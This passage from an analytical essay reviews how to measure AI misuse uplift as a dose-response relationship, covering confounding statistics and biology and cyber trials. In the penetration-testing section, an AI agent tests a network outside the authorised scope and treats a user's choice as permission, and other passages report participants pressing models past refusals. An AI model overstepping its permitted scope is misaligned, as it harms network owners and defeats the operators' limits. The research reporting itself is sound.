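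The control must also have the same hidden confounders as the main comparison. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends listing those confounders beforehand and stating which way they should bias the result. Shoplifting would be a poor control for hacking because people usually shoplift for different reasons. People who send threatening letters might have a more similar motive, but a chatbot can help write the letters. General-purpose AI can help with so many crimes that it is hard to find an outcome it could not affect.

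Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's concepts and caveats, explains that an association in the control may come from measurement error instead of confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and leave no association. If motivated people attacked more often before a model's release but were also better at avoiding detection, records from that period might show no association despite the confounding.

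### How strong a hidden confounder must be

VanderWeele and Ding's E-value starts from the other end and asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be. It is the smallest risk ratio that the confounder must have with both the exposure and the outcome, after adjustment for everything the study measured, to explain away the observed ratio. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

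If heavy AI users attempt harm at three times the rate of light users, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. A confounder could explain the whole association if it were 5.4 times as common among heavy users as among light users and multiplied the rate of attempts by 5.4, but not if it were weaker in both respects.

The E-value assumes that the two associations are equally strong, but a motive may be only moderately uneven between heavy and light users while making an attempt thousands of times as likely. The more general formula is:

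largest possible distortion = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times as common the confounder is among heavy users, and b is the factor by which it multiplies the rate of attempts. Setting the distortion to 3 gives the following requirements.

| Motive multiplies attempts by | How many times as common motive must be among heavy users |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 |
| 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

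If motive is nearly necessary for an attempt, a threefold imbalance in motive is enough to explain the result, which is Cornfield's condition again. A tester who reported only the E-value of 5.4 would make the result seem more robust than it is. In the population of a million, the E-value for the 83-fold ratio is about 166, but an 83-fold imbalance in motive explains the whole ratio.

Some papers use a looser test. *The impossible confounder*, which applies Cornfield's inequality to COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the product of a and b be at least the observed ratio. If a and b are both 2, a confounder would pass that test for a ratio of 3, since 2 × 2 = 4, but by the formula above it could produce a distortion of only 1.33. Passing the looser test is therefore not evidence that a confounder could explain the result. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows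 that even VanderWeele and Ding's limits are not always exact, so the largest possible distortion is sometimes smaller than the formula implies.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. This matters a lot when attempts are rare. A study that found 18 attempts at the low dose and 36 at the high dose, in groups of equal size, would have a ratio of 2 and an E-value of 3.4. Its 95% confidence interval would start at about 1.14, which has an E-value of 1.5. If motive were nearly necessary for an attempt, it would have to be only 14% more common in the high-dose group to bring the lower limit to 1.

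Collecting more data would narrow the interval but would not make the ratio more robust to confounding. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding: the evidence of an association was statistically stronger for childhood leukaemia than for ovarian cancer in mothers, but the E-value was lower for leukaemia (1.8) than for ovarian cancer (3.4). They add that the same E-value is more reassuring in a study that has already adjusted for more confounders, so an E-value of 5.4 would be more reassuring if the tester had already adjusted for criminal history and technical skill. It would still not cover other problems, such as missing attempts or badly measured doses.

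### Whether the gradient makes a result more robust

Larger ratios require stronger confounders to explain them away, so a tester might try to make the result more robust by comparing only the highest and lowest doses. Rosenbaum (2016), in *The cross-cut statistic and its sensitivity to bias in observational studies*, describes the common practice of removing the middle doses and responses and calculating a ratio from the extremes. He says the reason for this practice seems to be Cornfield's argument.

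Researchers had often recommended looking for a dose-response pattern without saying how much it helps. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, Rosenbaum (2004) proposed a way to measure this. Design sensitivity is roughly the amount of hidden bias that a very large study could withstand if the effect were real. Researchers can use it to calculate how much a gradient helps in each design, and the benefit may be small.

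The smoking data and the invented AI data show the difference, though with simple risk ratios rather than Rosenbaum's measure. The ratio is about 9 when all smokers are compared with non-smokers, and about 60 when only heavy smokers are. A hidden factor would have to be far more unevenly distributed between the groups to explain the second ratio, and nobody could suggest one. Fisher was therefore too quick to call the gradient a reiteration, because a rival theory has to include an imbalance large enough to explain the ratio at every dose.

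In the AI example, medium and heavy users together attempt harm at 21 times the rate of light users, and heavy users alone at 83 times. Confounding could explain the second result only if the imbalance in motive were about four times as large as the first result requires. The actual imbalance is also about four times as large, so the steeper result is no better protected against confounding. A gradient is more useful when the share of motivated people can't rise with the dose, for example because a lottery or an outside event determines who gets more help.

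## What the biology trials show about dose

Randomised trials assign access to AI by lottery. The largest in a biology laboratory was run by Hong and colleagues. It measured uplift, not attempts, but it also recorded how much each participant used the models, and the researchers drew a conclusion about dose-response from those records.

### An eight-week laboratory trial

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups worked in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.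 The staff told them what to achieve but not how.

The researchers called three of the five tasks the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did them as separate and partly simplified exercises. Succeeding at all three therefore did not show that someone could carry out the whole process from start to finish.

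Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the ratio of the two groups' success rates for each outcome.

| Outcome | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
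| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and AI access may have affected who stayed.

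The trial could easily have missed a large effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people completed it, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers chose to combine the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 86% probability that it is above 1, meaning that AI helps.

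The upper limit is probably the most useful part of this estimate. It makes a fivefold uplift on a typical task very unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models. It is less reassuring about long projects, where small gains can multiply. If AI made each of six independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 8 times as likely to succeed. The trial had too few completions to show whether gains multiply in this way.

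### Token use and success at growing cells

Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier users were more likely to succeed at growing cells. They limited the analysis to this task because few people succeeded at the later ones. The odds ratio was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). They concluded that people who used the models more did not perform better, which "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between access and outcomes.

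The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio compares the odds at two doses. Here the doses are one standard deviation apart in average tokens per session. A standard deviation measures how widely people's use varied, so the odds ratio of 1.39 is not the effect of using one more token, doubling use, or being a heavy user rather than a light one.

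The next table converts the odds ratio into success rates, assuming that people with average token use succeeded at the AI group's overall rate of 69%.

| Odds ratio per standard deviation | Success rate, one standard deviation below average use | Success rate, average use | Success rate, one standard deviation above average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (lower limit) | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| 1.39 (estimate) | 61% | 69% | 75% |
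| 2.73 (upper limit) | 45% | 69% | 86% |

The trial's best estimate is that heavier users succeed 14 percentage points more often than lighter users. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall in success with heavier use to a very steep rise.

In the same analysis, Hong and colleagues found that nonverbal reasoning predicted success when they combined both groups (odds ratio 1.91, interval 1.24 to 2.94). Within the AI group alone, the odds ratio was nearly the same, at 1.84, but it was no longer significant. The smaller sample can explain this, so it is not good evidence that reasoning ability stops mattering when people have AI. The token analysis also used only the AI group, so it could have missed a real effect for the same reason.

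If the true odds ratio were 1.39, an analysis with an interval this wide would find a significant result only about 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance, researchers would need roughly 650 people with AI access, more than eight times as many as they had.

Token use was also a poor measure of the help people received with growing cells. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so their average token use included questions about other tasks. Someone who succeeded early could also keep using tokens afterwards, and those tokens can't have contributed to the success. Errors like these tend to make a real gradient look flatter.

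Participants also chose their own dose, so people whose cells kept dying may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. Conscientious people might ask more questions and take better care of their cells, which would exaggerate the benefit. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.39. Researchers could reduce the first problem by counting only the tokens people used before their first attempt at the task, though this would not remove differences in diligence.

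The trial's other records suggest that more use often did not bring more useful help. The models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photograph of their cells. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success either (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

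Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model effectively may take more skill than four hours of training can provide. This is plausible and would explain a weak relationship between tokens and success. If they are right, tokens are a poor measure of dose, and success might still rise with the amount of correct advice people followed.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

The evidence of uplift is much stronger for answering questions than for handling cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* studied two groups of novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without science degrees, several with backgrounds in subjects like English or film, answered a total of about 200 questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with technical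 backgrounds and programming skills did the longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 mentioned at the start is an odds ratio, although the paper's abstract also presents it as a ratio of accuracies. An accuracy of 5% is equivalent to odds of 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. People with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as people without it.

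The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies depends on how accurate people are without AI. If their accuracy were 50%, the same odds ratio would mean 81% accuracy with AI, which is only 1.6 times as high. A tester who mistook odds ratios for ratios of accuracy would therefore overstate the uplift most on easier tasks.

The corrected figure is still a large effect, and its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87 as an odds ratio) is well above 1. But the same ten people received most of the questions, and some of them may have had experience in testing language models. The result is therefore better evidence of how AI helps across many questions than of how it helps across many kinds of novice.

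The study also provides some evidence about dose, because participants submitted their best guess every half hour. Scores improved over time only among people with AI, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. This is more informative than comparing heavy and light users, because the control group's flat scores suggest that extra time alone did not cause the improvement. But participants still chose their own dose, since they could stop when they felt they were making no progress. Those who kept working may therefore have been the ones the models helped most.

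AI also made people more confident, including when they were wrong. Participants who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy with AI and about 35% without it. If motivated users react similarly, access to a model could lead more of them to make an attempt without making most of those attempts competent. The study did not test this, and confidence about an exam question may have little to do with willingness to commit a crime.

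### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that again tested practical work, with only ten participants. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

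Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference by giving the control group a source of help other than AI.

The number of successes in the control group after a second attempt is unclear. The paper reports that three people had succeeded by then, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. The AI group had four successes, so its lead was either one person or two.

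The researchers' observations may be more useful than the totals. Participants complained that the model's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. In both cases a person could receive a lot of text or speech but very little help, which is another reason to distrust tokens as a measure of dose.

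### Whether newer models give more uplift

If uplift rises with a model's capability, trials of newer models should generally find larger effects. The early effects were small. A 2024 RAND study found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with language models and those made with only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25 on a 10-point accuracy scale, but neither increase was significant.

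Later planning trials found that AI helped more. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Plans by people who had Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures than plans by people who had only the internet.

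Anthropic has since reported trials with experts in its system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. According to the late 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as without it. In a trial described in the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

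| AI tested | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers, up to 5 hours | Small gains, not significant |
| Claude 4 models | People given up to two days | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Much higher scores |
| Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without AI |
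| Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | Virus-reconstruction task | 1.97 times the score |
| Claude models of 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Plan for a catastrophic scenario | 1.7 times the score |

The written trials suggest that uplift has grown since GPT-4, but they differ too much to form a curve. OpenAI said that its sample, scoring, model version and shorter sessions might explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's, even though both groups studied models from about the same period. Even evaluations of a single model can give different results, as the ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed, so a gap between two models' results may have nothing to do with their capabilities.

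The maximum score also limits the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it. Because the maximum is 1, experts who average 0.37 without AI can do at most 2.7 times as well with it, while people who average 0.10 could do up to ten times as well. The ratio of 1.7 in the latest trial is therefore no evidence that uplift has fallen since Opus 4.5, and a larger ratio among novices would not necessarily mean they gained more in absolute terms.

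Laboratory trials do not yet show a trend in either direction. Anthropic ran an eight-person trial in 2024 and saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. The tasks were basic, so there was little room for a model to help. The Los Alamos pilot was too small to show a trend, and the trial by Hong and colleagues tested several models together without assigning people to older or newer ones.

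Repeating that trial with current models would be a much better test, because the tasks and the type of participant would stay the same. One of its organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial, so a single trial becomes dated quickly. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but the organiser thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

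### How forecasters revised their estimates

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the trial's result with predictions from people who did not yet know it. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest from the result, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

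The respondents also estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

New beliefs about AI can't explain all of this change. The trial also showed that novices without AI were less capable than most respondents had thought, which is a reason to lower the estimate whether or not models help. The estimate includes outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents, and accidents at professional laboratories have little to do with what novices can achieve. Given the trial's low statistical power, a small revision seems reasonable.

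Parry and colleagues then asked how the risk would change if a future trial had different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates form a predicted dose-response curve relating novice performance to harm, based on what informed people expect rather than on observed harm. The expected risk rises less than proportionally, since a fivefold rise in novices' success only about doubles it.

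Respondents expected slow progress in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. With 77 people in the group, a rise from 5.2% to 7% would mean one or two more successes, so a repeat of the same size could not confirm the 7% forecast even if it were exactly right.

### Whether to study novices or experts

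Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Experts can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. A flat curve among novices would then be misleading evidence of safety, because experts could already be benefiting. Past cases lend this concern some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

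The main argument for studying novices is that, even if only a tiny share of people want to cause mass harm, a country will have many more such novices than such experts. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 motivated novices, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and 2 motivated experts, each with a 5% chance. Without AI, each group would have 0.1 expected successes, so which group matters more would depend on how much AI helps each one.

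If AI makes the novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the experts twice as likely, it adds 0.04 expected successes among novices and 0.1 among experts. If it makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed, it adds 0.9, and they become the greater concern. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of roughly 1.4 times for a typical task, so on these numbers experts would matter more for now. That could change with the next generation of models, or with better estimates of how many motivated people are in each group.

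The direct evidence that experts gain more is weak. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the experts gained more than three times as many points as the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI also gave the experts a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. The two groups therefore differed in both dose and skill, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

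The expert trials in Anthropic's system cards are more recent, but they measured written work. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experts in the laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts are scarce and their experience varies widely. METR's writer thinks researchers should begin piloting studies of experts now, including teams of experts working on new designs. To account for the variation in experience, each expert could do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

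### Anthropic's precautionary decision

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not wait for a laboratory trial to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for earlier models. These include classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. The model had improved so much on tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

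Anthropic based the decision on what the model could do and how severe a biological attack might be. It did not claim that anyone had used a model to carry out such an attack, so the decision is not evidence that misuse had increased. The decision illustrates Hill's argument that the evidence needed for an action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking a narrow set of requests has little effect on most users, while a successful attack with a contagious virus could kill a very large number of people.

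Hong and colleagues later reported that, in a trial that included Claude Opus 4, novices with AI completed the core sequence no more often than novices without it. This does not show that the decision was a mistake, because Anthropic's standard was whether it could rule out a meaningful uplift, and a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds cannot do that. METR's writer adds that classifiers take months to develop, so a company that started work only after a trial had found a large effect would have no tested safeguards ready when it needed them.

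## What the cyber trials show about dose

Researchers can study a cyber attack from start to finish more easily than a biological one. They can build a target network, let people attack it for a day without endangering anyone, and check how far each person got. Some cyber trials have therefore tested complete attacks as well as separate skills.

### RAND's trial of 2025 models

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to groups with or without access to AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants used as chatbots. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from beginning to end.

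AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people at any skill level completed a chain. This result is nearly uninformative for the two harder chains, because almost everyone failed them.

With AI, completion of the easiest chain rose by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore narrow the gap between unskilled and skilled people, but they call the evidence limited. An invented trial with the same uplifts shows why. It has 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and 30% of the novices and 50% of the technical participants finish without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' uplift would run from −3 to 39 points. The interval for the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would run from −17 to 43, so a trial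 of this size couldn't establish which group gained more.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was significant. These figures include only people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, their slower times would make AI seem to speed people up less than it did.

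There is better evidence that novices gain more than experts on one narrower task, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs each, one of them, chosen at random, with AI. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding (score divided by minutes taken) nearly doubled and was similar to the experts' rate, which hardly changed.

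Basque and colleagues also found that people who named and annotated more parts of a program by hand tended to understand it better. The number of names and annotations that came directly from the AI had no significant relationship with understanding.

### Help at the start of an attack

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout an attack. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

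The two kinds of help can have similar effects on how many attacks succeed but very different effects on how many people keep trying. In the invented example below, 100 novices start a five-step attack, and anyone who fails a step gives up.

| Invented case | Chance of passing the first step | Chance of passing each later step | People who continue past the first step | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
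| No AI | 40% | 50% | 40 | 2.5 |
| Onboarding help only | 70% | 50% | 70 | 4.4 |
| Execution help only | 40% | 60% | 40 | 5.2 |

The last two rows would look nearly the same in a trial that recorded only completed attacks. But outside a trial, onboarding help could lead 30 more people to try their skills on real systems. Most would fail, but defenders would still have to deal with their attempts. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

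RAND recruited the participants and told them what to attack, so the trial did not count real attempts. People who persist in a legal exercise might not persist when they could go to prison. The early questions may also have been the kind that a chatbot answers best, and if so, the pattern would be weak evidence about persistence. Researchers could check by recording how long people keep working after they get stuck. If AI does increase motivation, motivation is a mediator, and testers should not adjust for it.

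Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, points to the complicated tools and obscure procedures that put novices off hacking contests. Her study followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to attempt challenges from a national competition. With one participant and no control group, the study can illustrate how a beginner gets started with AI but can't measure how much the AI adds.

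### Refusals and the dose received

In RAND's trial, models refused requests from half of the participants with AI access. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which is about a fifth of everyone with AI access. Everyone with AI access was assigned the same dose, but the refusals slowed some of them down and reduced the help they received. A count of prompts would still make those people look like heavier users.

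The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to models that sometimes refuse. That is the right measure for judging public products as people normally find them, but it probably understates what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards. For a rough upper limit on the easiest chain, suppose that the fifth of users who needed repeated follow-ups got no benefit, and that refusals were as common among novices as among all users. The novices' average uplift of 18 points would then imply an uplift of 22.5 points among those who could use the model freely.

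Refusals are unlikely to be the main reason people failed the harder chains, since half of the people with AI had no refusals and hardly anyone completed those chains. Comparing people who had refusals with people who did not would not reliably show the effect of refusals, because people who got further into an attack may have made more requests that a model would refuse.

### The same challenges with AI agents

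RAND's retest changed both the model and how it was used. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They wrote simple prompts that contained no real expertise, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours.

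This is a very large rise in the capability of AI that the public can buy. The retest did not measure human uplift, because RAND's own researchers ran the agents and there were no novices or control group. A novice might fail to install the software, or not notice that it had stopped. If only 60% of novices could get an agent working, and it then succeeded 90% of the time, about 54% of them would complete a chain that almost nobody completed in 2025. The size of the uplift is unknown, but it would be small only if installation problems stopped a great many novices. No published trial appears to have given novices the agents of 2026 and compared them with a control group.

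The retest also can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of using an agent. To do that, researchers would have to test the old models as agents and the new ones as chatbots. Another problem is that one agent used progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. That is a realistic danger if a company only partly repairs a system after an attack, but it makes the second agent's task easier than the first's. Using a fresh copy of the target for each run would prevent progress from carrying over.

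The retest also did not measure attacks on real systems. Its targets were vulnerable by design and had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders too, and they recommend tests with active defenders. They still think it is reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

Capability has increased further since then. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, acting alone, broke into a hardened simulation of a company network. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the network as the most difficult that AISI had built. AISI had not planted a route for attackers, so the models had to find an unintended one. This answers one objection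 to artificial challenges, which is that their designers usually know a solution exists.

How much human skill such models need is less clear. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in real settings had found that the models might still need significant human expertise. The December models may need less, but only a trial with people can measure the difference.

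### Experienced testers with an agent

The most recent trial did give people an agent, though they were not novices. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They recruited 40 people with practical experience, paired those with similar experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI, namely Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this combination partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing for safety reasons, so refusals reduced the dose less than they might have with another model.

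Each participant had eight hours and a separate copy of the same simulated company network. Some machines were accessible from outside, while others were on internal networks that participants could reach only after breaking in. Experts checked every reported weakness and scored its severity from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also let the agent attack the network once without a participant.

| Outcome | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | Agent alone, one run |
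|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. This is strong evidence of uplift for experienced people on this network, although someone without AI got the highest individual score, 158, compared with a best of 135 with AI.

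The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it never got into the internal networks, while most people using the same agent did. It spent its time on one web application that yielded many findings but no way in. One participant started with the same application, noticed that progress had stalled, and told the agent to try another, through which they got in. A single run is weak evidence of what the agent usually does. Still, a tester who used its score to measure the dose would have overestimated the average user's findings and missed how much further people could get with the agent.

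Several things could explain the difference from RAND's first trial, including the use of an agent, the newer model, how rarely the model refused and the participants' experience. The trials also measured outcomes differently. Yu and colleagues gave credit for each weakness, so a person could improve without completing a whole attack, and the results were not stuck near zero.

Counting partial progress requires careful checking. People with AI submitted 411 possible findings, and the experts rejected about a quarter of them. People without AI submitted 139, and the experts rejected about a fifth. Accepting every claim would have slightly overstated the uplift, giving a ratio of 3.0 instead of 2.7.

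Yu and colleagues also compared heavier and lighter users within the AI group. Token use ranged from 44 million to 1.5 billion per person. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlation between the score and the number of times a person intervened in the agent's work was 0.70. Both correlations were statistically significant, but with only 20 people the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for tokens and 0.4 to 0.9 for interventions.

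This looks more like a biological gradient than the result for growing cells did. But the participants again chose their own dose, and success could have increased it. Someone who broke into the internal networks had more machines to attack and more decisions to make. The largest share of interventions, 31%, came after people had gained some access and were trying to extend it.

Token use also predicted individuals' scores poorly. Two people each used about 500 million tokens. One intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third person scored 126 with 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens. The person who intervened 83 times may have directed the agent better, or may have had more to do because the attack was going well.

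### Harmful conduct without harmful intent

The researchers told participants which parts of the network they were allowed to test. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went outside those limits, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people took 87% of the AI group's 505 actions, so the number of people is a better guide than the number of actions. Excluding those four and their partners leaves 11 of 16 people with AI and 2 of 16 without it who went outside the limits.

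Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with AI were more reckless to begin with. But they got further into the network, which gave them more opportunities to go out of bounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because at least two of the 15 went out of bounds without a valid finding on an internal machine, and so did the agent when it worked alone.

The AI initiated some of the actions. In one case, a participant asked the agent to test connections to two permitted networks, and the agent found a third and tested that too. In another, the agent offered a forbidden network as one of several options, and the participant chose it. The agent later recognised that the network was outside the original limits but treated the choice as permission. People could prevent such actions when they noticed them. One participant told the agent not to touch the forbidden targets it had identified,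 and it obeyed.

None of this counts as a cyber attempt, because the participants were doing authorised work and apparently did not intend harm. But on a real network, the owner of a forbidden machine would see an unauthorised intrusion. Investigators who counted intrusions from victims' records could find that intrusions increase with AI use even among people with no malicious motive. That relationship could be causal, but describing it as AI leading more people to attack would be misleading.

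Confounding by malicious intent is a weaker explanation for a gradient in unintended intrusions than for one in attempts, because unintended intrusions can cause harm without a motive. Testers should count unintended intrusions separately from attempts, and include them only when the misuse outcome is harm or unauthorised access.

Yu and colleagues' survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience gives a hint about dose, measured by how much work people delegated to AI. Yu and colleagues asked those who used AI which problems they encountered most often. Going beyond the permitted scope or safe limits was among the main problems for 1 of 18 people who used AI for small pieces of help, 7 of 27 who delegated separate tasks, 9 of 54 who made decisions jointly with it, and 26 of 60 who gave it a whole goal. The share was highest with the most delegation, but it fell between separate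 tasks and joint decisions. The respondents had also chosen how to use AI, and people who delegate whole goals may do longer or riskier projects.

Hacking contests have produced similar reports. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes behaviour consistent with contestants using AI systems they could not fully supervise or predict.

### Teams that chose their own condition

NeuroGrid, the hacking contest mentioned earlier, provides a much larger comparison. The training company Hack The Box held it in November 2025, and the company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. The teams had entered separate competitions, although the company calls this a controlled comparison. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes one competition as an AI-only event with $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. diemoeve,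 in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering the "Human-Only" event alone and finishing in the top four. The comparison has the same weakness as company usage logs, because people who had built or learned to run a hacking agent could differ from the other entrants in skill, preparation and determination.

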